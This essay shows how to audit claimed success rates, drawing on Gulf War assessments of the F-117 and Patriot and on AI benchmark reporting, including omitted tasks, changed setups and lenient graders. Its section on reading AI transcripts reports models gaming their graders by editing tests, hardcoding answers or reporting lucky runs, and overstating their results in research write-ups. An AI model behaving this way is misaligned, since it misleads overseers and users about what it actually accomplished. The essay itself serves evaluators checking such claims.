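The Pentagon itself used the wrong denominator, which understated the F-117's accuracy. Commenting on a draft, it accepted that GAO had corrected "exaggerated information", but argued that delivering two out of every five bombs on target was still a huge advance in accuracy. The 41 per cent figure includes strikes that delivered no bombs. Of the bombs that pilots did deliver, more than half hit even in GAO's worst case. The Pentagon's broader point still holds, since Butt had found one bomber in three within five miles of its target, and GAO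 itself called the F-117's performance highly effective.

Other defenders of the aircraft attacked the audit as a whole. Frederick Frostic, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, called it simplistic because the advanced weapons had faced the toughest defences and GAO could not fairly compare them with older ones. Kenneth Bacon, a Pentagon spokesman, made the same objection in remarks reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, saying that a .350 hitter in the National League is not the equal of a .350 hitter in high school. The magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996), an editorial on an earlier summary of the audit, made a similar argument about difficult targets. It also quoted Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, who complained that GAO had averaged all the strikes between one damage assessment and the next, so that an attack on intact defences counted the same as a later,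 easier one.

These objections are fairly strong when applied to GAO's comparison of one aircraft with another. GAO counted how many of each type's targets were fully destroyed by the end of the war, and found that the F-117 and the much cheaper F-16 had almost the same ratio of successes to failures. If planners reserved the F-117 for the hardest targets, that ratio understates its effectiveness. Several types of aircraft also often bombed the same target, and GAO admitted that it usually could not tell which had done the damage.

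These objections barely weaken the recomputed hit rate. GAO was comparing the F-117's performance with the claims made for it, and a miss against a hard target is still a miss, even if the difficulty may excuse it. Iraqi defences also cannot explain the strikes on which no bomb was dropped, because GAO found no case in which enemy fire, or a pilot's attempt to avoid it, prevented a release. The editorial did not discuss the hit count.

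### Benchmark tasks left out

AI developers also leave trials out of the denominator. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but in 2025 OpenAI reported scores on 477. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, the solutions to the other 23 would not run on the company's computers. OpenAI lists those tasks and recomputes the score with them counted as failures, which lowers it from 54.6 per cent to 54.6 × 477 ÷ 500, or 52.1 per cent. Reporting both figures is good practice because readers can choose between them.

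When GPT-5 came out that August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) listed the same 23 omissions but gave only the higher score, 74.9 per cent. Counting the omitted tasks as failures lowers it to 71.5. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) had reported 74.5 per cent for the model of that name on all 500 tasks, and noted that OpenAI's scores covered only 477. GPT-5's published score was therefore 0.4 points higher than Opus 4.1's, but its recomputed score was three points lower. To stay ahead, GPT-5 would have had to solve at least 16 of the 23 omitted tasks, or 70 per cent, which is slightly below its rate on the other 477.

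Counting omitted tasks as failures gives a lower bound, which is probably too harsh here. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, describes a similar problem in *SWE-bench Verified*. It leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines. When it checked the effect on another developer's results for GPT-5 Mini, which had attempted all 500 tasks, the score changed from 59.9 to 59.8 per cent. Other models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once, so these were not unusually hard tasks. OpenAI's 23 tasks are a different set, but it also dropped them because of computing problems rather than the model's answers.

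Exclusions are much more dangerous when they depend on the system under test. In April 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested OpenAI's o3 model at its highest reasoning setting. The model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82 per cent of those right, or about 30. Its score on all 100 could therefore have been anywhere from 30 to 93 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that the quickest answers were the most accurate, and that the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that models with less computing power also failed. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. At the medium setting, where o3 answered 93 puzzles, it counted the other seven as wrong and published a score of 53 per cent.

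An auditor should therefore ask why a trial is missing. If the model ran out of time on a puzzle, the trial belongs in the denominator, as does an F-117 strike stopped by cloud, because the customer gets nothing in either case. A task that won't run on the tester's computer can more reasonably be left out, because the fault is in the test setup rather than the model.

Even harmless omissions matter more as scores rise. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) puts Claude Opus 5 at 97 per cent in September 2026. The 23 tasks that OpenAI used to omit make up 4.6 per cent of the benchmark, more than the 3 per cent that Claude Opus 5 failed.

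### o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated o3 on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that Epoch AI wrote with funding from OpenAI. Many of the problems take specialists hours or days. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25 per cent, while earlier models had scored less than 2 per cent. OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that Epoch AI then measured o3's score at about 10 per cent.

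A gap of 15 points on about 300 problems is too large to be luck, but the two figures come from different models. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was not the model it had shown in December, and that it had tuned the released version for chat and other products. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had made that version cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology.

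The amount of computing had changed as well. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had attributed the 25 per cent to "aggressive" settings, meaning that the model could do far more computing on each problem. OpenAI's published results from December also included a lower score that roughly matched Epoch AI's, but most people remembered the one from the demonstration.

Finally, the questions were different, because Epoch AI revised FrontierMath after the demonstration. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's usual scores are based on 290 private problems, from a version dated February 2025.

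In August 2025 OpenAI published its own score for the released o3, 15.8 per cent. The fall from 25 to about 16 per cent is between two of OpenAI's own measurements, and the change of model and the smaller budget probably explain most of it. The remaining six points or so of the gap are the difference between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for the released model. That difference may come from the software around the model, the reasoning setting or the choice of problems, and some of it could be chance.

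Differences from set-up alone can be even larger. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online essay, points out that OpenAI reported 32 per cent for a smaller model, o3-mini, while Epoch AI measured 11 per cent with its own software. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing, but said it did not fully know the company's methods. OpenAI's own figures are also hard to reconcile with each other, since they give o3-mini twice the score of the released o3.

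The 25 per cent figure was therefore probably accurate for a costly prototype, but it was too high for the product people could use in April 2025. Epoch AI was right to publish the lower number.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the test, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42 per cent of the original problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, all models then scored higher while their order stayed about the same. This suggests that correct solutions had been marked wrong under the old answer key, so both the 25 and the 10 per cent figures may have been too low.

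Benjamin Todd notes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models had reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath by September 2026. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32 per cent by the end of that year. The corrected answer key accounts for some of the rise, but anyone who took the drop from 25 to 10 per cent as a sign that AI was stuck on hard mathematics was proved wrong within a year and a half. An audit can establish that a score was inflated when it was claimed, but the lower score did not show how far models could improve.

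### A checklist for recomputing an AI score

- Retries: ask how many attempts the model had at each problem, and who or what chose the final answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the 48 hardest problems. It solved six each time, or 13 per cent, but not the same six. If a success in either run counts, the score is eight, or 17 per cent. That is less than the 23 per cent one would expect if every problem were equally hard and the attempts independent, so it is unsafe to calculate the benefit of retries from a single run. The average of single attempts should be the main figure, with any best-of-several score beside it.

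- Exclusions: get a list of the missing trials with a reason for each, then compute the score twice, once with all of them as failures and once with all as successes. If the ranking of two models changes between the two calculations, the published scores cannot settle which is better. Where the model ran out of time or computing budget, count a failure. Epoch AI does this on FrontierMath by giving no credit for a problem on which the model submits no answer.

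- Versions: write down the version of the model, the questions, the scaffold and the grader. Graders are easy to forget. On a test of following instructions through a long conversation, GPT-4.1 went from 38.3 to 46.2 per cent when OpenAI had a different AI model mark the answers. Scaffolds matter as much, and Epoch AI found that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly after it upgraded its own in February 2026. A chart that joins results from before and after such a change will show progress that no model made.

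- Error bars: for a score *p* on *n* problems, the margin of error is roughly 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 75 per cent on 500 tasks it is about four points, so the 0.4 points between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 meant very little even before anyone argued about the missing tasks. Comparing two models task by task can give a tighter answer. Small sets are treacherous: Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of one group of 28 problems and 55 per cent of another group of 20, and that even this difference was not statistically significant. The formula covers only luck, however. For the F-117's 2,040 bombs it gives a margin of less than two points, while the dispute over what counted as a hit was worth 25.

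## Checking the evidence for each reported success

A success rate with the right denominator can still be wrong if some of the recorded successes never happened. GAO could use the F-117's tapes to review its hits one at a time. But the crews of the Patriot, an American missile used to shoot at Iraqi missiles in the same war, recorded very little, so the Army had to use craters, debris and telephone notes to work out which shots had succeeded.

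The Patriot began as an anti-aircraft missile, and in the 1980s the Army adapted it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. In early 1991 Iraq fired about 80 Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia. These were Soviet-designed missiles that Iraq had lengthened to fly farther. Nobody had used a missile defence in combat before. Television viewers around the world watched Patriots explode, apparently on top of the incoming Scuds. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, General Norman Schwarzkopf once gave the Patriot's record as 33 out of 33, and President George Bush as 41 out of 42.

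The Army's own figures then fell in stages:

| Date | Army's claim | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | 45 of 47 Scuds intercepted | 96% |
| May 1991 | 80% in Saudi Arabia, 50% in Israel | 69% |
| April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel | 59% |

The last two overall rates come from *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), written by six physicists whom a panel of the American Physical Society had asked to look into the dispute. It weights the Army's regional rates by the number of Scuds engaged, about 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. For April 1992, this gives (0.70 × 28 + 0.40 × 16) ÷ 44, or 26 out of 44. An engagement means all the shots at one Scud, typically two. The 44 include the Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran after a software error kept the Patriots there from firing. The Army counted this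 as a failure.

All of these figures date from after the war, so they differ because the Army changed its assessment of the evidence, not because the Patriot's performance changed.

### Warhead kill, mission kill and no kill

The Army sorted engagements into three outcomes, which Hildreth (1992) described to Congress in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*. In a warhead kill, the Patriot made the Scud's warhead explode or burn up, or turned it into a dud. In a mission kill, the Patriot diverted the Scud and the defended area suffered no significant ground damage. An engagement was "no kill" if the warhead exploded fully on the ground and caused significant damage.

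Under these definitions, an engagement in which the Patriot misses completely is not a failure if the Scud explodes in empty desert, because it causes no significant damage. Inaccurate Iraqi fire therefore improves the Patriot's score. Such cases may have been common. *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992), by the House Committee on Government Operations, found that many Scuds on the Army's list of warhead kills had come down in the desert, in the sea or in thinly populated areas.

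A mission kill was even harder to establish, because the Army had to know where the Scud would have landed if nobody had fired at it. The lengthened Scuds often broke apart on the way down, and the front section could then corkscrew. Sullivan and colleagues point out that this must have made the Patriot's predictions of where they would land less accurate. They add that one or a few 50-gram Patriot fragments could not knock a warhead noticeably off course by impact alone, although damage to its shape might. In its April 1992 study, the Army claimed four mission kills, two in which the warhead was deflected and two in which it exploded with much less than its full force.

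### What the Army had to go on

The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders decided against attaching portable ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down during an attack. Operators could press a button to print what was on their screens, but during a missile attack they had more urgent tasks. Hildreth found printouts for only about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, and they showed that a Patriot had detonated on its target in only one case.

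The computer displayed a sign of a probable kill, which misled the crews. A Patriot can destroy its target without hitting it, because a small radar in its nose, the fuze, sets off the warhead when it detects something nearby. The Patriot project's chief engineer told GAO that the fuze could fire at up to six times the required distance, where the chance of a kill was extremely low or zero, and that the system would still record a kill.

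A miss at 60 metres is much worse than one at 10 because the pellets spread out as they travel. Postol (1992), a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Congress that the Patriot warhead sprays about 1,000 pellets forward in a rough hemisphere, and that beyond 5 to 10 metres even a single hit becomes increasingly unlikely. At 10 metres the pellets have spread over 2π × 10², or about 630 square metres. Seen from the front, a Scud warhead covers about 0.6 square metres, so roughly one pellet should hit it. At 60 metres the same pellets cover 36 times the area and the chance of a single hit falls to about one in 40, but the screen showed the same symbol at both distances.

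With so few recordings, the Army relied on what people reported and on what they found on the ground. Its early 1992 assessment still put the Patriot's success at about 70 per cent. That assessment rested on two documents, and GAO traced both to their sources. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from telephone calls during the war. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. In others, the telephone note recorded a Scud as diverted, but the spreadsheet listed its warhead as destroyed. The officer in charge of the spreadsheet was not surprised, because he had made it to keep himself and his colleagues up to date and had never meant anyone to use it to measure performance.

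The other document was a draft report on ground damage in Saudi Arabia. It covered only about a third of the engagements there, although the Army cited it as evidence for all of them. One engineer did the fieldwork over five days in February 1991 and 19 days in March. He always arrived days or weeks after the impact, when people had often filled in the crater and taken away the debris, so he relied heavily on photographs and on interviews with Patriot crews. One photograph in the draft was supposed to show a warhead that a Patriot had disabled, but it showed a fuel tank.

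The draft also assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead in the air unless someone found warhead damage on the ground. But some units had never looked for damage, so less careful searching led to more reported successes. Hildreth found a case in which the Army reported no ground damage although American and Saudi officials had found Scud and Patriot debris in a crater.

Even a good search would have needed a comparison with Scuds that nobody had fired at. The House Committee on Government Operations reports that some of these also broke up in flight, and that their warheads were duds or had burned only partly. The Army treated the same behaviour as crucial evidence of a kill when a Patriot had been fired at the Scud.

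The Army dropped the spreadsheet, gathered more records from individual units and sent a team to Israel to discuss why Israeli officials rated the Patriot so much lower. The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* quotes a spokesman, Major Peter Keating, as saying that the Army had gone back to the raw data on every shot. This work produced the April 1992 figure of 59 per cent.

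### Why 9 per cent is not the success rate

In September 1992 GAO reviewed this revised study, concentrating on the quarter of engagements in which the Army had high confidence of a warhead kill. The Patriot project's deputy manager explained that "high confidence" meant the Army was surer of these cases than of the rest, but not absolutely sure. GAO found strong evidence in about 9 per cent of all engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing that the Scud had slowed sharply and shed debris. In another 16 per cent the evidence was weaker. Typically, computer data showed that a Patriot had come close, and nobody had reported damage on the ground.

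Converted into approximate numbers of Scuds, the Army's scores and GAO's findings fit together like this:

| Army's score in April 1992 | Scuds | Share of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead kill, high confidence, strong evidence | 4 | 9% |
| Warhead kill, high confidence, weaker evidence | 7 | 16% |
| Warhead kill, medium or low confidence | 11 | 25% |
| Mission kill | 4 | 9% |
| Failure, including two unknown outcomes | 18 | 41% |

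The 9 per cent figure covers only the engagements in which somebody preserved good proof of a kill. A Patriot could have destroyed a warhead over the sea or unsearched desert without leaving such proof. The four well-supported cases are therefore close to a minimum, and the Army's 26 are a maximum if we accept its list of failures. On this evidence alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 9 to 59 per cent. GAO did not choose a figure and titled its report *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*.

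The House Committee on Government Operations went further and wrote that a strong case could be made for only 9 per cent. It added that the Patriot might have hit more, on still weaker evidence, but a headline can easily omit that qualification. The published abstract of GAO's report is inconsistent about the figure. One sentence gives 9 per cent as a share of Patriot launches (about 14 of the 159 missiles fired), while elsewhere the abstract gives it as a share of engagements.

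Some well-placed people thought the true number was near the minimum. Hildreth testified that the Army's 1991 data supported a claim of only one warhead kill. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, and Dan Shomron, its chief of staff, later said that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel, where the Army claimed about six. The Israelis searched each impact site quickly, so their opinion deserves some weight. But they counted any explosion on the ground as a failure, and they have not published their studies.

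### What the news cameras recorded

Television crews had filmed many of the engagements. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) used these tapes to test the Army's figures.

Lewis and Postol did not know how far away a camera had been or which lens it had used, so they could not measure distances in metres directly. Instead, they used the Scud's own movement as a scale. A video camera takes 30 frames a second, and at the usual height of an interception, 10 to 12 kilometres, a Scud falls at a little over two kilometres a second, so it moves about 70 metres between frames. When a Patriot explodes, the air stops its hot gas within a few metres, and the fireball then stays almost still. Lewis and Postol took the first frame that showed a fireball and measured the distance on the screen from its centre to the Scud. They then divided this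 by the distance the Scud moved on the screen between frames.

The Patriot could have exploded at any moment in the thirtieth of a second before the first frame that shows the fireball. In that time the Scud could have moved up to one frame length, or 70 metres. A Scud that appears *N* frame lengths from the fireball was therefore at least *N* − 1 lengths away when the Patriot exploded. Lewis and Postol counted a clear miss only if *N* was about three or more. The Scud was then at least 2 × 70 = 140 metres away, which rules out a kill because the Patriot's lethal distance was 5 to 10 metres.

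A flat picture also doesn't show depth. If the Patriot exploded on the Scud's path, the camera's angle shortens the miss distance and the reference length by the same proportion, so the calculation is still correct. If it exploded well off the path, it missed regardless of the calculated distance.

On 26 January 1991, a crew in Riyadh filmed two Patriots fired at one Scud. The first exploded roughly 630 metres behind the Scud. Lewis and Postol suspect that this Patriot never found its target and self-destructed, as it was designed to do in that case. In any case, pellets from an explosion behind a Scud cannot catch it, because they fly backwards relative to the Scud.

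Lewis and Postol analysed up to 32 shots at 17 Scuds in this way, by the physicists' count. The Patriot clearly missed in 24 of them. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so the shot might have been a kill. They found nothing in between, so drawing the line at two frame lengths instead of three would not change the result. For the eight possible kills, they looked at what happened next, such as whether something bright came out on the same course and whether there was a flash when it reached the ground. They had no usable picture of the interception for another 12 Scuds, so they scored those from flashes and damage alone.

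In all, they scored 29 engagements, two of which may be duplicates. They counted 28 failures, one probable failure that may have been outside the defended area, and no warhead kills. The Army's 59 per cent success rate implied only 18 failures in the entire war, so the two sets of scores cannot both be right, even if the Patriot succeeded in every engagement that was not filmed.

### The objections to the videos

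The Army and Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, argued that news videos could not show whether an interception had succeeded. The Army's test range at White Sands reviewed 140 tapes, nearly all of them edited broadcasts, and concluded that they contained no useful information about the Patriot's performance. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington think tank, argued that the frame rate was so slow that even a perfect interception would usually appear as an explosion behind the Scud. He was right, but the effect could explain an apparent miss of 70 metres, not one of 630 metres. Lewis and Postol had also allowed for it by subtracting a whole frame length.

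In *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), GAO sided with the critics, reporting that the tapes could not reliably show how many Scuds the Patriot had hit or missed. The tapes lacked depth, ran at 30 frames a second instead of the 120 to 250 used in missile tests, and might have been spliced together from different engagements. But GAO had done no technical review of the videos. It relayed the opinions of experts it had interviewed, some of whom worked for the Army or for industry. Most of the report's points concern precision, and footage too imprecise to distinguish a hit from a near miss can still show a wide miss.

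The most substantial reply came from Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*. Robert Stein and John Kantelis worked for Raytheon. They sorted the 29 engagements by the best evidence that each had failed:

| Best evidence of failure | Scuds | Reply by Stein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive damage on the ground | 8 | Accept as failures |
| Every visible Patriot clearly missed | 4 | Two were successes |
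| Flash on the ground | 12 | A flash need not be an exploding warhead |
| Bright object leaves the fireball on the same course | 3 | A disabled warhead would fly on |
| Other | 2 | Reject |

The largest group of the 29 cases in this table depends on flashes. Miss distances alone decide only four cases, though people had argued for years about those distances and about frame rates.

Stein and colleagues also complained that the Patriot could hardly have passed such a test. If it had punched a hole through a warhead's electronics, the Scud would have kept falling, glowed as before and struck the ground hard. Only a Scud that disintegrated in the air would have counted as a success, and nobody had claimed any of those. The objection is a good one, because the videos can prove a miss but seldom a kill. The absence of kills in 29 engagements is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Lewis and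 Postol counted an engagement as a failure when there was no proof of a kill, which came close to reversing the Army's mistake of counting one as a success when there was no damage.

The Raytheon authors constructed an example in which the three-frame rule goes wrong. A Scud has fallen to about five kilometres and slowed to one kilometre a second, a Patriot approaches at an angle of 30 degrees, and the camera is only seven degrees off the line of the Scud's fall. A frame length then shrinks on the screen from 70 metres to about four. The Patriot passes within 10 metres and disables the Scud, but appears to have missed by 3.8 frame lengths. The example seems sound, but it depends on an unusual view. Only one of the 32 shots was filmed from nearly head-on, and the clear misses averaged about ten frame lengths. The Raytheon authors did not claim that the method usually fails. Their argument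 required it to fail for two Scuds, because they said that searchers had found fragment holes or embedded Patriot parts in the debris from both.

The flashes are harder to judge. Sullivan and colleagues thought them consistent with burning explosive from a detonated warhead, but a flash could also come from leftover fuel or the force of the impact. Sullivan and colleagues also reasoned that a warhead reaching the ground either explodes or is a dud, and the Army had recovered only three duds from the Scuds it engaged. Stein and colleagues replied that the Army used "dud" only for warheads intact enough to identify, and that others had failed to explode and left small craters.

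By the physicists' own figures, an intact Scud hits the ground with about 2,700 megajoules of energy, more than the 1,100 in its explosive, so it might well flash without exploding. But a warhead that has broken away is much lighter and slower, so it hits with only about 74 megajoules, a fifteenth of what its explosive would release. Most of the Scuds appear to have broken up, and no video shows an intact one reaching the ground. Six of the 18 flashes also came with extensive damage. Most of the flashes were therefore probably exploding warheads, though some may not have been.

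### The physicists' verdict

The physicists checked the method in detail but did not rescore the tapes. They concluded that the method was sound, that the Army should have used the videos, and that the Patriot had very probably performed very poorly. One of the six, O'Dean Judd, agreed that the videos were useful but doubted that the bright object in them was always the warhead.

The strongest argument against the Army's claim uses only the 19 engagements inside the defended area that had either extensive damage or a flash on the ground. Even this subset has one more failure than the 18 the Army allowed for the whole war. The result depends on the flashes. Without them, only the eight cases with damage and the four clear misses remain, and 12 failures are compatible with the Army's figure.

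But defending the Army's figure of 59 per cent would require discounting many of the flashes. Even if four of the 11 flashes without reported damage were false alarms and both disputed misses were kills, the videos would still contain 8 + 2 + 7 = 17 failures. The Army could then be right only if the Patriot had failed just once in the other 27 engagements. So 59 per cent was almost certainly too high, and the true rate was probably far lower, although nobody can say whether it was 5 per cent or 30.

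During their six-year inquiry, the physicists put many detailed questions to Lewis and Postol, but according to Stein and colleagues they did not consult the critics again after a single meeting in May 1993. If they had, they might have learned earlier what the Army meant by a dud. They proposed settling the matter by comparing the videos with the Army's secret scores for each Scud. The American Physical Society offered to do this in 1994, but the Pentagon declined, saying that another review would add little. By then, the Patriot's reputation had already helped justify budget requests for missile defence.

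### Reading what an AI model did

Someone who audits an AI test usually has the kind of record that the Patriot lacked. The scaffold can save a transcript of everything the model wrote, every command it ran and everything that came back. But a benchmark score is computed from the grader's verdicts, so people can publish one without anybody having read a transcript.

Like the Patriot's fuze, a grader registers a success when it detects something that normally goes with success, such as a program passing its tests. A model can produce that sign without doing the work. A model asked to repair a program might edit the tests, write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or find a solution in a file that the tester forgot to delete. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. It makes the score wrong even when there is no intent to deceive.

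The problem affects leading models. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheats. The model had just scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a command-line benchmark, against 88.0 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. This doesn't show that it cheated on that benchmark, but with a lead of 0.8 points, one improper pass in a hundred would reverse the order, and only checking the transcripts could rule that out.

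A model can also report a lucky run as a success. In the CIFAR speedrun, people and AI models compete to train a small image-recognition program as fast as possible. Training involves chance, so the same code does a little better or worse each time. If a submission reaches the required accuracy in only 5 per cent of runs, a model that tries it 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success, which it can report. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, an online post about Anthropic's Claude Fable, scores each solution by running it 200 times. Such a submission would reach the required accuracy in only about ten of those runs, which would show that the reported success was luck.

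An auditor can seldom read every transcript, but can estimate the share of false successes by reading a random sample of the reported ones. If the auditor reads 60 and all are genuine, the share of false ones is probably below 5 per cent (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number read). If six of the 60 are false, the best estimate is 10 per cent, give or take about eight points, and the auditor should read more before correcting the score. It also makes sense to read every success on tasks that no other model has solved, since a flaw in the grader could explain the result.

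A success obtained by exploiting the scoring should count as a failure at the task. The auditor should still report it separately, because finding a flaw in a grader takes skill, and someone worried about AI breaking into computer systems would want to know about it. In some cases, whether a success counts depends on the claim being tested. A model that finds a published solution on the web has cheated if the claim is that it can solve new problems, but has arguably done its job if the claim is that it can fix a customer's software. The tester should decide which claim to test before running the test.

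Auditors need to read failed attempts as well. MINT Research's newsletter *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the ARC benchmarks. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted its older actions too. When testers let the model keep its reasoning and summarised the older material instead of deleting it, its score on the public tasks rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Someone who saw only the original score would have concluded that the model was bad at the puzzles.

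### Testing the grader

The Patriot's developers could have tested its kill indicator by checking what it displayed after known misses. Crews in Israel in effect ran this test by accident. The Israeli analyst Reuven Pedatzur testified that on their first day with the system, the crews reported hits on warheads that flew on and exploded.

The same test works for an AI grader. The auditor collects some answers known to be right and others known to be wrong, runs the grader on both, and records how often it rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones. METR tested its maintainers this way with 47 human-written changes, but those could show only whether the maintainers were too strict. To find out whether a grader is too lenient, the auditor needs wrong answers, preferably plausible ones written by someone trying to fool it.

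The two error rates can then correct the score. Let *p* be the reported pass rate, *f* the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and *r* the share of right answers that it rejects. The true success rate is (*p* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f* − *r*). Suppose that a grader passes 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 5 per cent of right ones:

| Reported pass rate | True success rate | Share of passes that are false |
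|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 7% |
| 20% | 12% | 44% |

The same grader barely affects the score on the easier test but badly inflates it on the harder one, because a model that fails most tasks produces many wrong answers that the grader can mistakenly accept. First successes on very hard benchmarks, which also attract the most publicity, therefore need the closest checking.

The correction assumes that the model's wrong answers resemble the ones the auditor used to test the grader. They may not, especially if the developer trained the model with a similar grader, because training rewards any answer that passes, including tricks that nobody thought to test. Auditors therefore still need to read the transcripts. If they use another AI model to do this, which is often the only practical way to get through thousands, that model is also a grader and needs the same test.

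### When a model reports on itself

AI agents now carry out long projects and write up the results, and a busy reader may see only the write-up. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models can do original AI research. Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method that would match one human researchers had recently developed, which the models had not seen. Their experiments cost thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, but their write-ups overstated their results.

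Epoch AI could compare the models' results with those of a known human method. Someone using the same models on an unsolved problem would have only the experiments and the write-up, and would need to rerun the experiments. Two newer models did better, but they did not fully solve the task either. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

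A Princeton project called CRUX had human experts check the work of AI agents. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers human researchers had found but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers, and the original researchers reviewed and rejected both. Those researchers knew the subject as well as anyone could, though they may have been biased toward their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and the agents' logs so others can judge whether the rejections were fair. A second model with different software failed in the same ways. According to MINT Research, the co-authors also wrote down their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that the outcome was obvious.

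Neither study proves that AI models generally exaggerate. Both used open-ended research, where even an honest person can struggle to judge how good a result is. As Butt concluded from his crews' reports, an account by whoever did the work is a claim to be checked against other evidence.

### A result that carries its own check

In some fields, an AI system can supply everything needed to verify its result. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before it. Reading it at one line a second,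 without a break, would take a person more than six months. Lean's community certified the proof the next day after several independent checks, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

This proof is much easier to judge than the Patriot was, because the evidence is complete and public, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check. The check rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it, so it does not matter that Anthropic employs Alpöge and hopes to sell Claude, or whether Claude described the proof accurately. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own computer checks confirmed both the first proof and a shorter version of 76,000 lines posted five days later.

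People still have to confirm that the statement at the end of the proof is the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody has added an extra assumption, but this involves only a tiny part of the text. The checking program could also contain an error, which is a good reason to use more than one.

The certificate covers the theorem, but a claim about Claude's ability needs more evidence. The certificate does not record how much of the work Alpöge did. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. The certificate also gives no success rate, since a checked proof looks the same whether it was the first attempt or the thousandth. It does establish beyond reasonable doubt that a mathematician working with Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is better evidence than any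 demonstration of the Patriot provided.

Other kinds of work allow a similar check. Anyone can check a claimed factorization of a large number by multiplying the factors, and a tester can check a claimed way into a computer system by running the attack on a copy. But no program can yet certify that a maintainer will be happy with a piece of code in two years, or that an experiment tested what it was meant to test. Somebody still has to examine each reported success of this kind.

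## Comparing the test with real use

A genuine, correctly counted success in a test can still be a poor guide to real use. The claim usually becomes broader as people pass it on. For example, an engineer reports that a gun met most of its specifications on a test range. A manager shortens this to "the gun works", and a general reads the summary and concludes that the gun will protect his tanks. Nobody has lied, but the general is assuming that the gun can cope with enemy tactics, bad weather and worn-out parts, which the test didn't include.

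Anyone who extends a result to new conditions assumes that the differences don't matter. That assumption is sometimes safe. For example, a computer-checked proof is as valid on one machine as on another. The assumption is often unsafe for weapons, and checks on three American programmes of the 1980s gave quite different results.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was a pair of radar-directed 40-millimetre guns on a tank chassis. The US Army wanted it to protect troops near the front line from helicopters and low-flying aircraft, and planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion. To get the gun quickly, the Army approved production in 1982 and put off much of the testing. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes the two tests that decided whether the program would continue.

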